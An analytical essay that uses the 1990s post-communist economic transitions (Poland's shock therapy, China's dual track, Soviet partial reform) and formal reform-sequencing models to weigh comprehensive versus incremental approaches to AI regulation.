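# Building AI Oversight Quickly or Gradually: Lessons from the Post-Communist Transitions

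## The 1990s reforms and the question for AI rules

In the post-communist transitions, some thirty countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union replaced central planning with market economies after 1989. No government had a tested plan. Economic theory explained how an established market economy works but gave very little guidance on how to create one, so the countries tried reforms at different speeds and in different orders. Ten years later, their results differed widely.

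Legislators now face a related choice with artificial intelligence. They can write most of the duties, categories and authorities into one law before anyone has much experience with the technology, or they can pass narrower measures and add to them as evidence comes in. The 1990s are relevant because many governments attempted roughly the same reforms at the same time. Their advisers argued about the reforms in print, and at least one wrote ten years later about where he had been wrong.

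### What a planned economy lacked

In a planned economy, ministries decided what factories made, who received it and at what price. By 1989 Hungary and Poland had loosened this system considerably, but the state still owned about 90 percent of industry across Eastern Europe. Lipton and Sachs (1990) described the starting point for reform in *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe*, written while they were advising Solidarity, the trade union movement that led Poland's first noncommunist government. Ministries or local authorities founded enterprises and arranged their financing. Enterprises hardly ever closed, and after Poland introduced a bankruptcy law in 1983, the authorities liquidated only 11 state firms under it. The average plant of a Polish state enterprise employed 378 people, compared with about 80 in a sample of Western economies. Small suppliers were so scarce that a shoe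 company would make its own cardboard boxes.

Less visible requirements of a market economy were also missing: company law that defines what a shareholder owns, courts used to commercial disputes, auditors, financial regulators, and banks that can judge whether a borrower will repay. The planned economies had institutions called banks, but these mostly passed on money that planners had already allocated. In *Whither Reform?*, an address he gave as chief economist of the World Bank, Stiglitz (1999) thought that the word "bank" had confused both the Western advisers and the people they advised. He likewise thought that bankruptcy codes do little without independent judges trained to use them.

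Then there were prices. Lipton and Sachs used a small model to show what it costs to hold them down. Suppose that a single good has an official price P and a fixed supply S, and that households want to spend an amount Y on it. When Y is larger than P × S, excess demand is

ex = (Y − PS) / Y.

People compete for the good by queuing, or by paying somebody else who has queued, until the time they lose has eaten up the gain from the low price. Total welfare is then

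U = S(1 − ex) + wN,

where N is the time people have outside work and w is the value they put on an hour of it. If households bring 125 zlotys to shops that hold goods with an official price of 100, excess demand is 0.2, and the queues destroy a fifth of the value of the goods. Higher wages make this worse, because they raise Y and leave S where it was. The model also has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to judge a reform by its first results. When a government frees prices, measured real wages can fall sharply while people live no worse than before, since the official figures left out the queue.

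### The components of reform and five countries

In *Privatization in Eastern Europe*, another paper of the period, Sachs and Lipton named three fronts on which governments had to act. Stabilization meant ending inflation and shortages by cutting budget deficits and credit. Liberalization meant freeing prices, opening foreign trade and letting new firms start. Privatization, which they thought the hardest, meant moving state enterprises into private hands. János Kornai, the Hungarian economist whose work on shortages they relied on, later wrote that these three would not be enough without enforced laws on bankruptcy, accounting and banking, a fourth component usually called institution building. A government could do most of stabilization and liberalization by decree, but privatization needed buyers, or some substitute for them, and institution building needed trained people, who were scarce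 everywhere.

Poland reformed first, under Tadeusz Mazowiecki's government, which took office on 12 September 1989 as hyperinflation was breaking out. On 1 January 1990 it launched a programme designed under the finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz. The programme became the standard example of shock therapy, or the "big bang", which means launching most market reforms at once or within months. The government freed all but about 5 percent of consumer prices, cut subsidies, devalued the zloty from 6,500 to 9,500 to the dollar and let importers buy foreign currency at that rate without rationing. Consumer prices were on average 78 percent higher in January than in December. By March monthly inflation was about 5 percent and most queues had gone, but unemployment had risen from under 50,000 in January to about 266,000. Grzegorz Kolodko and Nuti date the severe recession that came with the programme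 from late 1989 to mid-1993. Kolodko was not a neutral observer, because he ran the finance ministry from 1994 to 1997.

Czechoslovakia also made a sharp macroeconomic adjustment in 1991, and then went further than Poland in privatizing state firms. Václav Klaus championed voucher privatization, in which the state gives citizens certificates to exchange for shares in those firms. Hungary preferred to sell its firms, often to foreign investors, and put off stabilization until 1995, when it came close to financial collapse.

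Russia also ran a voucher scheme in the early 1990s, and after 1995 it added "loans for shares", in which private lenders took stakes in state companies as security for loans to the government. China had started its reforms in 1978, and its communist party stayed in power. The country used a dual track, in which the planned sector kept its old prices and obligations while new firms traded at market prices. This is the best-known case of gradualism, which means introducing reforms in stages so that later steps can depend on the results of earlier ones.

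### The argument over speed

Sachs, Lipton, Balcerowicz and the Swedish economist Anders Åslund all argued for moving fast, partly because they thought the reforms depended on one another. Lipton and Sachs called the transition a "seamless web". New firms need realistic prices to respond to, and prices cannot be realistic while there is excess demand. A government that tightens credit before prices are realistic has no rational basis for deciding which firms should close.

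Reformers in Poland had already seen gradual change leave the state heavily involved in the economy. The communist government loosened planning in steps during the 1980s, cutting the share of inputs under central allocation from 70 percent in 1982 to about 10 percent in 1989. But other schemes introduced in 1982 still involved the state in about 80 percent of producer-goods sales in 1986, and managers kept bargaining with officials over credits, subsidies and taxes.

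The rest of the case for rapid reform was political. Balcerowicz believed that the months after the fall of the old order were a time of "extraordinary politics", when citizens would accept changes that they would later resist. Fischer and Sahay (2000), in *Finance & Development*, single out this idea as particularly influential in the debate. Lipton and Sachs feared that if governments waited, workers, managers and officials in declining industries would combine to block reforms. They also thought that officials who had spent a lifetime in planning were badly placed to regulate monopoly prices or run an industrial policy, so they preferred simple, radical measures even where theory recommended subtler ones. Free trade, for instance, could hold down a domestic monopoly's prices without officials having to work out the right price.

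Peter Murrell, the economist most associated with the evolutionary case against shock therapy, based his argument on the limits of what reformers could know. According to the literature review *What Are the Lessons from Post-Communist Transitions?* (Roháč, 2013), he reasoned that societies run largely on local knowledge, much of it embedded in existing organisations and routines, so a government that sweeps these away can damage the new private sector along with the old state one. Murrell therefore wanted the old sector to continue under its old rules for a time, with new rules for new firms.

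Kornai's objection was narrower and concerned ownership. In *Making the Transition to Private Ownership* (2000), he contrasted two strategies. Under "organic development", the private sector grows mainly through new firms, while the state sells its own companies at fair prices, preferably to outsiders who will invest, and lets chronic loss-makers go bankrupt. Under "accelerated privatization", the state tries to dispose of its companies quickly, usually by giving them away. Kornai had recommended organic development in 1989, when only a small minority of Western academic economists agreed with him. Ten years later, he thought experience had shown that it was the better strategy.

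Stiglitz joined the argument late in the decade and added that markets depend not only on law but also on trust and habit, which no government can decree. He compared the reformers to someone who burns off old house paint with a flamethrower and then complains that he can't repaint because the house has burned down.

The replies have some force. Roháč, who sides with the fast reformers, points out that a staged programme asks more of a government than a sudden one. Ministers must work out which measures will win support, who will gain and lose from each, and what legal order a market will need before it exists. They often get even the simplest of these wrong. Roháč cites a 1998 study by Branko Milanovic which found that pensioners, whom most people took for the main victims, were the biggest winners. Roháč also doubts that Eastern European voters, who had seen similar half-measures under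 communism, would have tolerated politicians who used a dual track to keep part of the central plan in place. Åslund and two co-authors argued in 1996 that rapid reform encouraged institutions to develop.

Dabrowski, Gomulka and Rostowski, three economists from the Warsaw research centre CASE, called Stiglitz's address a "blistering attack" in *Whence Reform?*. But the two camps agreed on more than this tone suggests. Lipton and Sachs wrote in 1990 that many of their conclusions paralleled Kornai's, and they expected privatization to take many years. Kornai supported stabilizing all at once. In *Ten Years After The Road to a Free Economy*, Kornai (2001) praised Poland's programme of 1990 and Czechoslovakia's of 1991, and regretted that his own country had waited. He admitted failing to foresee the deep recession, and paying too much attention to what a drastic package could achieve and too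 little to the slow institutional reforms that would make it last. Even Stiglitz had "no great quarrel" with shock therapy as a cure for inflation. The two camps still disagreed about whether shock therapy could also produce owners, courts and regulators.

Neither side could tell whether the political window for reform was about to close. Kornai thought the claim could be neither confirmed nor denied. With hindsight, Czech democracy was in no danger of a communist restoration, but in 1991 nobody could be sure of that. People who want to legislate on AI before the industry grows too strong to regulate are making a similar claim, and it will be about as hard to check at the time.

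### Four choices inside two slogans

Kornai called "gradualism versus shock therapy" a false dichotomy because it treats speed as the only measure. The slogans combine at least four decisions: speed (how quickly a government acts once it has decided), scope (how much it takes on), sequencing (the order in which it acts), and reversibility (how hard a measure would be to undo once it is in force).

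Poland's record looks different depending on whether one considers speed, scope or order. The government freed prices and trade almost overnight but privatized large firms slowly, and Sachs (1992), in *The Economic Transformation of Eastern Europe*, already blamed organized interest groups for the delay. The programme was broad from the start, covering laws on competition, banking, tax and privatization, although the government knew that some of these would take years to carry out. It deliberately chose to eliminate excess demand first, while introducing competition, and to privatize afterwards. In the meantime, it restrained state firms with a punitive tax on large wage increases.

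Polish reformers were more careful to keep their choices reversible than their reputation suggests. They did not promise to hold the new exchange rate, and they barred enterprises from buying foreign currency for purposes other than trade, because the country's liquid reserves covered only about one month of imports from the West. They could have changed the rate if it had proved wrong. Advocates of voucher privatization, by contrast, wanted a change of ownership that nobody could undo, as a safeguard against the return of the communists.

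Other countries combined the choices differently. Czechoslovakia moved quickly on both stabilization and ownership. Hungary stabilized late but stopped supporting loss-making firms in the first half of the 1990s, sooner than the Czechs did, even though the Czech government talked more about free enterprise. We therefore know rather little about what a country did if we know only that it chose "shock therapy".

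### The same four choices for AI

For AI, speed is how soon a binding duty applies to a new capability or harm after it appears. Scope can be "horizontal" or "vertical", terms that O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) use in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*. A horizontal law covers many uses of AI, as the European Union's AI Act does. Vertical rules each cover one application, as China's first regulations did with recommendation algorithms and then synthetic media. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan found that the EU and China each also borrowed from the other's approach, and they expected neither approach to work in a pure form.

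Order means which steps come first. A government could, for example, make developers report what their systems do before it sets safety requirements, or it could set the requirements first and hire inspectors afterwards. Reversibility depends on how a rule is drafted, since one with an expiry date or a simple amendment process is easier to correct than one that needs a full round of legislation.

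A comprehensive early regime sets most AI duties, categories and authorities in one law before there is much experience to draw on. An incremental regime consists of separate, narrower measures that legislators add or revise as evidence arrives. Either type can be easy or hard to reverse, and either can establish the regulator before or after the duties.

Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, notes that industry groups warn against premature rules built on vague standards, while companies also ask for stable definitions to avoid complying with several inconsistent laws. He looks for guidance to the regimes for aviation safety, climate policy, organic food and open-source software, but not to the post-communist transitions. In those transitions, governments had to build courts, regulators and company law at the same time as the markets that would depend on them, though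 the reformers of 1990 were mostly removing state controls, while AI legislators are adding them.

A statute is only one part of the oversight regime a legislature has to build for AI. The statute defines who is covered and what they must do. A regulator, either a new office or an existing agency, interprets and applies those duties. Technical standards turn general phrases such as "adequate accuracy" into requirements an engineer can test. In the EU, standards bodies do much of this work, and O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan warn that industry has historically dominated them.

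The regulator also needs information, which it can get from tests before release, audits, incident reports and whistleblowers, or from a register like China's, where developers file details of their algorithms, including the sources of their training data. Finally, it needs sanctions, such as fines, liability for damage or an order to withdraw a product. Schiff observes that monitoring is generally thought ineffective without sanctions.

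These parts cannot all be put in place at the same pace. Kornai noted that a government can easily declare its currency convertible, but that organising a working system of international payments is much harder. Similarly, a parliament can pass an AI law in an afternoon, but committees take years to write the standards, and the regulator must compete with AI companies for staff. Until the standards are written and the regulator is staffed, a company may have a legal duty but no agreed way to show that it has complied.

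## Acting before the outcome is known

Both sides of the 1990s argument wanted reforms that would last. According to *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, big-bang reformers hoped that speed would constrain the next government, while gradualists ordered their reforms so that each one created supporters for the next. The two sides disagreed more deeply about how sure a government could be that the reforms would work.

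According to Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, the view that dominated Western advice treated the gains from reform as certain, because capitalism had succeeded in America and Western Europe and reformers only had to copy it. Roland's own side stressed "aggregate uncertainty", meaning that the result for the whole economy might be anything from very good to very bad. A reforming country could end up like West Germany after the war or like the Weimar Republic. Copying a successful country did not remove this uncertainty, because nobody knew exactly what had made it successful. Roland admits that his comparison is a little unfair, since he compares the fast reformers' ideas of 1990 with a rival view whose supporters had had ten years to learn. But he points out that economists predicted neither the collapse in output after governments freed prices nor two decades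 of rapid growth in China.

### A model with two reforms

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) formally models the choice. A government is considering two reforms, such as freeing prices and privatizing firms, and does not know how either will turn out. The reforms are complementary, meaning each works better with the other, and one alone leaves people worse off than before. The government can undo what it has done, but doing so causes losses of its own. The result of the first reform gives a clue about how the whole package would turn out.

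Under a big bang, the government introduces both reforms at once. The country lives with the result for one period, and then the government either keeps the package or pays to reverse it. Let F be the payoff of the full package, R the cost of reversing it, and δ the discount factor, which is the weight people put on the future. The expected value is

BB = (1 − δ)·E[F] + δ·E[max(F, −R)].

Under gradualism, the government introduces only the first reform. The country gets an interim payoff I, which is negative because half a package works badly. Then the government looks at the result. With probability q the news is bad enough for it to stop and pay r to undo the first reform. Otherwise it goes on to the second reform. Grigoriadis, in *Transition*, a set of lecture slides, splits the difference between the two strategies into three terms:

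GR − BB = (1 − δ)·I − (1 − δ)·BB + δ·q·(−r − V).

V is what the government could expect if it completed the package despite the bad news. The term with I is the "interim suffering" of living with half a reform. The term with BB is the loss from delay, since the benefits of a good package start one period later. The last term is the option value of early reversal, which is the gain from taking the small loss r instead of the large expected loss V. Gradualism is better when this option value exceeds the interim suffering and the loss from delay together.

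If the government could reverse reforms without loss, gradualism would have no advantage, because the government could test the whole package at full scale and drop it if it failed. The kind of uncertainty matters too. Grigoriadis shows that a big bang is at least as good as gradualism when everybody knows how many people will gain and lose, but not who. Trying one reform first helps only when people are unsure whether the package will succeed overall.

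### A worked example

Suppose that a package is good or bad with equal odds. A good one is worth 100. A bad one brings nothing in its first period and would do serious harm if it stayed, so the government reverses it in the next period at a cost of R. The discount factor is 0.9. The big bang is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.9 × R = 50 − 0.45R.

The government could instead take a trial step. This costs 10 in interim hardship, reveals for certain whether the package is good, and costs 5 to undo. In the next period the government completes a good package or undoes the trial, so the trial is worth

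−10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 5) = 32.75.

The trial is better once R exceeds about 38.

| Case | Trial first | Big bang |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal costs 20 | 32.75 | 41 |
| Reversal costs 60 | 32.75 | 23 |
| Reversal costs 120 | 32.75 | −4 |
| Reversal costs 60, trial reveals nothing | 10.7 | 23 |
| Reversal costs 60, interim cost is 25 | 17.75 | 23 |

When the loss from reversal is 60, the trial comes out ahead by 9.75. It loses 10 to interim hardship and 2.3 to delay, but gains 22.05 from the option of stopping early. If the trial reveals nothing, that option is worthless, and the government bears the hardship and delay only to face the same gamble as before.

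Real trials give only partial information. Suppose a trial is right only some of the time, and is equally reliable for good and bad packages. If the reversal cost is 60, the trial must be right about 86 percent of the time to do as well as the big bang. That is a demanding standard for a pilot scheme, and advocates of "trying it out first" rarely mention it.

### What the model implies for politics

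Dewatripont and Roland drew three results from the model. One is that a gradual package may be easier to start. When reversal costs 120, the big bang in the example has a negative expected value, so a sensible electorate would reject it but would accept the trial, because reversing the trial would cost little.

Another result is that a government should begin with reforms that are likely to please most voters and leave the painful ones until later. This works because the reforms are complementary. As Roland explains, voters cannot keep a popular reform for long without the others. They must either reverse it and lose what they have gained, or accept the next, less popular reform. If the government starts with the painful reform, voters get the bad news first and reverse it.

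The third result is Dewatripont and Roland's finding that gradualism may bring investment forward. Investors who fear that the government will reverse its reforms have a reason to wait, and gradualism may reduce the option value of waiting. In the working-paper version, Dewatripont and Roland (1993) added that stronger investment can make the reforms harder to reverse. Gradual reform may therefore, in some cases, be more permanent than rapid reform.

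Willems (2012) identifies a problem with the sequencing result in a chapter of *Essays on optimal experimentation* written with Sweder van Wijnbergen. The chapter points out that early success can be bad news for everyone still waiting. Suppose voters know that a reform will benefit 68 percent of the population and hurt 32 percent. If the government starts with the firms most likely to gain, and everyone involved does gain, all the losers must be among those who remain. Once a little over 36 percent of the population has gone through the reform and gained, the rest are more likely to lose than gain. They are still a majority, so if likely losses are as large as likely gains, they will vote to stop.

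Willems offers this as an explanation for some odd election results. In 2006, with the economy growing by 6.3 percent, Slovak voters removed Mikuláš Dzurinda's government, which the World Bank had praised as the world's best market reformer. Studies in a volume edited by Susan Stokes found that people in six countries, including Poland and East Germany, sometimes turned against reform as the economy improved. Such cases could have other causes, such as unequal gains. Willems also finds that the effect weakens when voters are unsure how many people will benefit, because each success then makes them more hopeful in general. Dewatripont and Roland's case for gradualism depends on this same uncertainty, so their result holds up best under the conditions their model describes.

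### When half a reform is worse than none

The fast reformers objected that if the reforms formed a "seamless web", as Lipton and Sachs thought, a government that introduced only one would bear the costs and get few of the benefits. In the model, this means a large interim cost. In the example, a cost of 25 is enough to make the big bang the better choice.

They often added that partial reforms create winners who will block the next step. Roland finds this hard to reconcile with their claim that the same reforms work badly. If a partial reform works so badly, it should be unstable, and the country should soon reform further or reverse course. The country can get stuck only if the partial reform suits somebody powerful.

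*Liberalization* (2005), a set of lecture notes on the transition, also stresses that gradual reform is different from partial reform. A gradualist may intend to complete every step over ten years, while a government that announces a big bang may abandon it halfway. What matters for the model is how bad the intermediate stage is and how long it lasts.

### How likely does a reversal have to be?

Merlevede and Schoors (2005) estimated the trade-off in *On the speed of economic reform*, a Bank of Finland discussion paper. They used data on 25 transition countries, scored on an index from 1 (central planning) to 4.3 (comparable to a market economy). They found that new reforms lowered growth in the year a government introduced them, while reforms already in place raised growth and attracted foreign investment. Reversing reforms also lowered growth, and did so more in countries that had reformed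 further. Twelve of the 25 countries saw their scores fall at least once.

They then simulated an average country, which completes its reforms in the fourth year on the fast path and in the ninth on the slow path. Without a reversal, the fast path has a deeper recession at first but higher GDP from the fifth year. With a reversal in the third year, the fast path falls behind the slow path and does not catch up within the nine years.

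A government that cares only about GDP at the end of the transition should prefer to go slowly if the probability of a reversal is above a threshold of between 41 and 52 percent, depending on the year of the reversal. If it also counts the output lost along the way, the threshold falls to between 26 and 31 percent. A politician whose voters will compare GDP levels at an election in the fifth year should choose the big bang only if the risk is below roughly 10 percent.

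Merlevede and Schoors also considered less well-informed voters, who ask only whether the economy is growing again by election day. They concluded that such voters would favour the big bang, because growth returns sooner under it. But this depends on a small difference in the figure for gradualist growth in the fifth year. Their main table gives −0.8 percent, while the detailed results in their appendix give +0.8, in which case both strategies would satisfy these voters.

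The simulation is better support for the model's logic than for gradualism in the real 1990s. Merlevede and Schoors assume that a reversal sends a country back to a score of 2, whatever score it had reached. In the third year, this is a fall of about 1.3 points for the fast reformer and a few tenths of a point for the slow one, so the fast reformer is bound to suffer more. The count of twelve real reversals includes any drop in the index, however small, so it overstates the risk of a collapse on this scale. Most importantly, the simulation gives both strategies the same probability of reversal, whereas Balcerowicz and his allies moved fast because they thought speed would lower it.

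In a debate in the IMF's magazine, *Avoid Hubris and other lessons for reformers* (McMillan, 2004) defended the step-by-step approach. Oleh Havrylyshyn argued for speed, finding that eight of the nine rapid reformers he counted in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union had done very well. But governments did not choose their speed at random. Merlevede and Schoors found that countries with better starting conditions also grew faster, and a country in good condition may find it easier to reform quickly. Havrylyshyn's count therefore can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of a good start.

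### China's two price tracks

China is the gradualists' main example because its dual-track system made the interim stage nearly painless. A single firm could operate on both tracks.

Suppose a steel mill must deliver 80 tonnes at the planned price of 100 yuan a tonne, when the market price is 200. Its old customers still get their steel at the planned price and the mill still gets its old revenue, so nobody loses what the plan had promised them. But the mill can sell any extra tonne for 200, so its decision to expand depends on the market price, as it would in a full market economy. Chinese farmers worked under a similar arrangement from the late 1970s, delivering a quota and selling the rest, and the government extended it to industry in the mid-1980s. Because output grew and the quotas did not, the plan covered a shrinking share of the economy. By the mid-1990s, the government had abolished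 most planned prices without the shock that Poland went through in January 1990.

In the model's terms, interim suffering was low and the first steps were informative. But the people who could buy steel at 100 and resell it at 200 were often officials and their friends, and this easy profit gave them a reason to resist a single price.

China also tried out reforms in particular places. In 1980 it opened special economic zones, where foreign investors and private firms could operate under looser rules, and the zones grew rapidly. Willems thinks reforming region by region can, under some conditions, avoid the loss of support that comes with reforming sector by sector. Each region has both winners and losers from reform, so success in one doesn't imply that the losers will all be in the others.

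The structure of the Chinese state made such trials easier. In *Why China's Economic Reforms Differ*, Qian and Xu (1993) noted that Chinese provinces were fairly self-sufficient, each with its own range of industries, while Soviet ministries each ran one industry across the whole country. A Chinese province could change its rules without disrupting production in other provinces. In the Soviet Union, a factory that changed what it made might leave a distant factory without its only supplier of some part.

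Xie and Xie (2015), in *Machiavellian Experimentation*, doubt the usual explanation for China's caution, that its leaders were unsure and decided to learn. They describe a party leadership split between reformers and staunch conservatives, in which any radical change needed the consent of both. They argue that the conservatives agreed to experiments because they were certain the experiments would fail and weaken their rivals, while the reformers agreed because they were equally certain of success. In their model, a leader with moderate doubts is the obstacle to experimenting, since neither outcome promises that leader a safe political gain. If they are right, China experimented because its leaders disagreed so strongly, and a more open-minded leadership might not have started at all.

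### The reply from Sachs and Woo, and the Soviet failure

In *Structural Factors in the Economic Reforms of China, Eastern Europe, and the Former Soviet Union*, Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo (1994) argued that Eastern Europe could not have followed China's path. When China's reforms began, about 70 percent of its workers were in farming and fewer than one in five worked for the state. New firms could hire peasants, who gained by leaving the land, while the state sector continued to operate. In Russia, only about one worker in seven was in agriculture, and almost everybody worked for the state in some form. New firms there had to draw workers out of state factories, which were unlikely to release them while subsidies kept their wages up. Russia had also industrialized in the wrong way and had to shrink much of what it had built, whereas China was a poor country just beginning to industrialize.

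Their argument explains why growth came more easily in China, but it does less to explain why the Soviet Union's partial reforms made things worse, since a large industrial sector does not by itself make shortages grow.

Those reforms began in 1987 under Mikhail Gorbachev. A new law on state enterprises, which took effect in January 1988, gave managers more control over wages and output, but the government kept most prices fixed and went on covering the enterprises' losses. Managers raised wages, and the budget deficit widened. The queues lengthened, as the model of Lipton and Sachs would predict. From 1988 the government also allowed private cooperatives, which could often pay more than the official price for materials.

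*The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) showed how this last step could do harm even if the cooperatives were useful businesses. Suppose a load of timber has an official price of 100, and is worth 150 to a state factory that makes railway wagons and 110 to a cooperative. The cooperative offers 105. The factory may not offer more than 100, so the supplier sells to the cooperative, and the economy loses 40 in value. When only some buyers are free to bid, materials go to them even if other buyers need them more. Suppliers across the Soviet Union broke their delivery contracts, and factories stood idle for lack of parts.

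China also had two prices, but its government continued to enforce the planned deliveries. The Chinese wagon factory got its timber first, and the cooperative bid for what was left. The two countries' half-reforms differed only in whether the state could make suppliers honour the old obligations while new ones developed. By 1990 the Soviet government no longer could. This difference supports the fast reformers' warning about Eastern Europe, where the old authority had also collapsed, but it doesn't show that a half-reform must fail.

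### From reform packages to new technology

David Collingridge described a similar problem for technology a decade before the transitions. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a society can easily change a technology while it is young, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct later, rather than always acting early or always waiting.

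In Dewatripont and Roland's model, the old order stays as it was while the government experiments, but in his dilemma the technology keeps spreading in the meantime. A government that delays an AI rule can still write a better one later, but it may lose the chance to change how companies build and use AI. It therefore has to compare how hard the rule would be to reverse with how hard the technology would be to reverse. Governments face the same problem in climate policy, where irreversible emissions are a reason to act early but irreversible investment in power stations is a reason to wait.

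The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to weigh a risk before there is much scientific evidence about it. Measures taken early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the harm.

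### Evidence-based AI policy

AI researchers came to disagree about how much evidence a government should demand before it regulates. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued against setting the standard of proof too high. They recalled that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s had called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argued that the available evidence on AI is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and because harms that have happened before are easier to document than new ones.

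*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) defended evidence as the basis for regulation, but called for policy that produces evidence rather than waits for it. It recommended incentives to test models before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for faults in good faith. Casper and his co-authors proposed 15 regulatory goals with much the same purpose. The two groups disagree about the burden of proof for stronger rules, but much less about what a government should do first.

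The transition model helps explain why they converge. A duty to disclose test results is easy to introduce and undo, and it can reveal a lot. Those same features made the trial step worth taking in the example. The objection about biased evidence also fits the model, because a trial is of little use if the people it is meant to test control what it reveals. A company that chooses which results to publish could easily lower a trial's reliability below the 86 percent needed in the example.

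Some risks are hard to learn about even with honest reporting. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI disaster is 2 percent without a certain rule and 1 percent with it. The chance of getting through three years with no disaster is then about 94 percent without the rule and 97 percent with it. A legislature that tried three years without the rule and saw no disaster would have learned almost nothing about whether the rule was needed. It would learn much more from a few years of incident reports on frequent harms, such as fraud or biased hiring software. The case for starting small is therefore stronger for common harms than for rare catastrophes.

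AI oversight measures also depend on one another. If a law obliges companies to submit safety tests but the regulator employs nobody who can judge them, companies pay for tests that give the public little except perhaps a false sense of security. A rule that binds only some developers might also push risky work towards the others, as Soviet timber went to the buyers who were free to bid. How serious this is depends on how easily the work can move. China's method of local trials may not transfer well, because a company can release an AI model everywhere on the same day. A region can test its own rules for using the model, but it cannot keep the model's effects inside its borders.

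### The cost of waiting

The worked example assumed that, apart from the discount, a good reform was worth the same whether it started now or one period later. If AI is moving fast, that assumption overstates the value of a trial, because a good rule may lose some of its value if it comes after the technology has already spread. If the trial still costs 10 and the reversal 60, the big bang is better once the delay cuts the good rule's value from 100 to below about 78.

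Forecasters have been poor at judging how fast AI advances. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. It found that the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18.

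Some forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He blames part of his error on expecting a recent acceleration to fade, and part on misreading the early scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20.

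Todd's evidence suggests that a legislature that set its timetable by expert opinion in early 2025 would have given itself too much time. But he also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment so far. The risk of waiting has therefore grown unevenly. It is probably highest for harms that follow directly from what a model can do, such as help with cyberattacks. It is probably lower for harms that depend on how quickly businesses reorganize their work, and for these there may still be time to learn from a trial.

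The same errors are also a reason not to fix detailed rules early. A law that listed the dangerous capabilities of 2025, or set its thresholds by that year's forecasts, would have needed revision within months. Faster progress makes delay more harmful and a rigid rule more likely to be wrong, so an early rule is worth much more if legislators can change it easily, for instance at a review date written into the law.

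## Partial reform and the winners who stop it

A review date lets legislators correct a rule but doesn't make them do it, and by then somebody may want to keep the rule as it stands. As Roland pointed out, a country can get stuck with a bad partial reform only if it suits somebody powerful. At the start of the 1990s, most people who studied economic reform expected its losers to resist it. Ten years later, many of them thought the people who had gained from the first reforms were the bigger obstacle.

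### The J-curve

Living standards during reform are supposed to follow a J-shaped curve, dipping before a long rise. The political scientist Adam Przeworski called the dip the "valley of transition", which a country must cross to become better off. Hellman (1998) explained the reasoning behind this view in *Winners Take All* before arguing against it.

The reasoning is that voters pay higher prices and lose their jobs now in return for a promise of later gains, which a government cannot stop its successors from breaking. The losses also fall on particular groups, such as the workers at a subsidised steel mill, while gains such as stable prices go to everyone. The steelworkers have a strong reason to organise, but hardly anyone will campaign for low inflation. The losers should therefore vote the reformers out and get the reforms reversed, and politicians who foresee this may never start.

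Many advisers concluded that reformers needed protection from voters until the reforms had produced enough winners to defend them. They recommended strong executives, long terms in office and decisions by technocrats. Gradualists also relied on winners, hoping each reform would create supporters for the next.

Hellman compared this forecast with what happened. Voters in six of the 11 most reformed countries did replace reformers with parties that promised milder policies. But the new governments mostly kept the reforms, and socialist governments in Hungary and Lithuania even introduced tough anti-inflation programmes. Hellman found that the World Bank's liberalization scores fell between 1989 and 1994 in only two countries, Bulgaria and Slovakia, each by 0.1 on a scale where 1 means fully liberalized.

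He probably undercounted the reversals. In his own table, Poland's score for private-sector entry also fell from 0.9 to 0.7 in 1993, and Merlevede and Schoors, using a different index, later found falls in many more countries. Still, the mass reversal people expected from the J-curve did not happen.

Secure leaders were not the best reformers either. Poland changed its chief executive six times by the end of 1995, and its governments lasted 14 months on average. The eight countries that had reformed least averaged fewer than one change each.

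### Who gains from half a reform

Hellman's explanation starts from the people who did well early on. His argument has five premises:

1. Some reforms take much longer than others. A government can free a price in a day, but it needs years to break up a monopoly or train judges.
2. The gaps between the reformed and unreformed parts of the economy create rents, meaning income from a privilege or a distortion rather than from producing something of value.
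3. A few well-placed people collect the rents, while the rest of society shares the costs.
4. Further reform closes the gaps and ends the rents.
5. Reform is a long series of separate decisions, many of them made between elections, and a small, rich group can influence these more easily than voters can.

The early winners will therefore support reform until their rents peak and then try to block further reform, though they do not want the old system back. Hellman called the result a partial reform equilibrium, in which those who profit from the distortions of a half-reformed system keep it that way.

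Russian oil is the standard example. *Why Has Russia's Economic Transformation Been So Arduous?* (Åslund 1999) reports that in December 1991 the state price of crude oil was 50 cents a tonne, or 0.4 percent of the world price. A few weeks later, a new government, with Yegor Gaidar running economic policy, freed most prices but not the price of oil, which was still 1 percent of the world level in the spring of 1992. Managers of state oil companies used their private trading firms to buy oil at the state price from the companies they managed, obtained export licences through friends in the trade administration and sold the oil abroad. At 1 percent of the world price, oil bought for $1,000 sold for $100,000, before transport and bribes. Åslund estimates the total rents from exporting oil, metals and other commodities in 1992 at $24 billion. That was 30 percent of Russia's GDP, which was very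 small in dollars that year because the rouble was weak.

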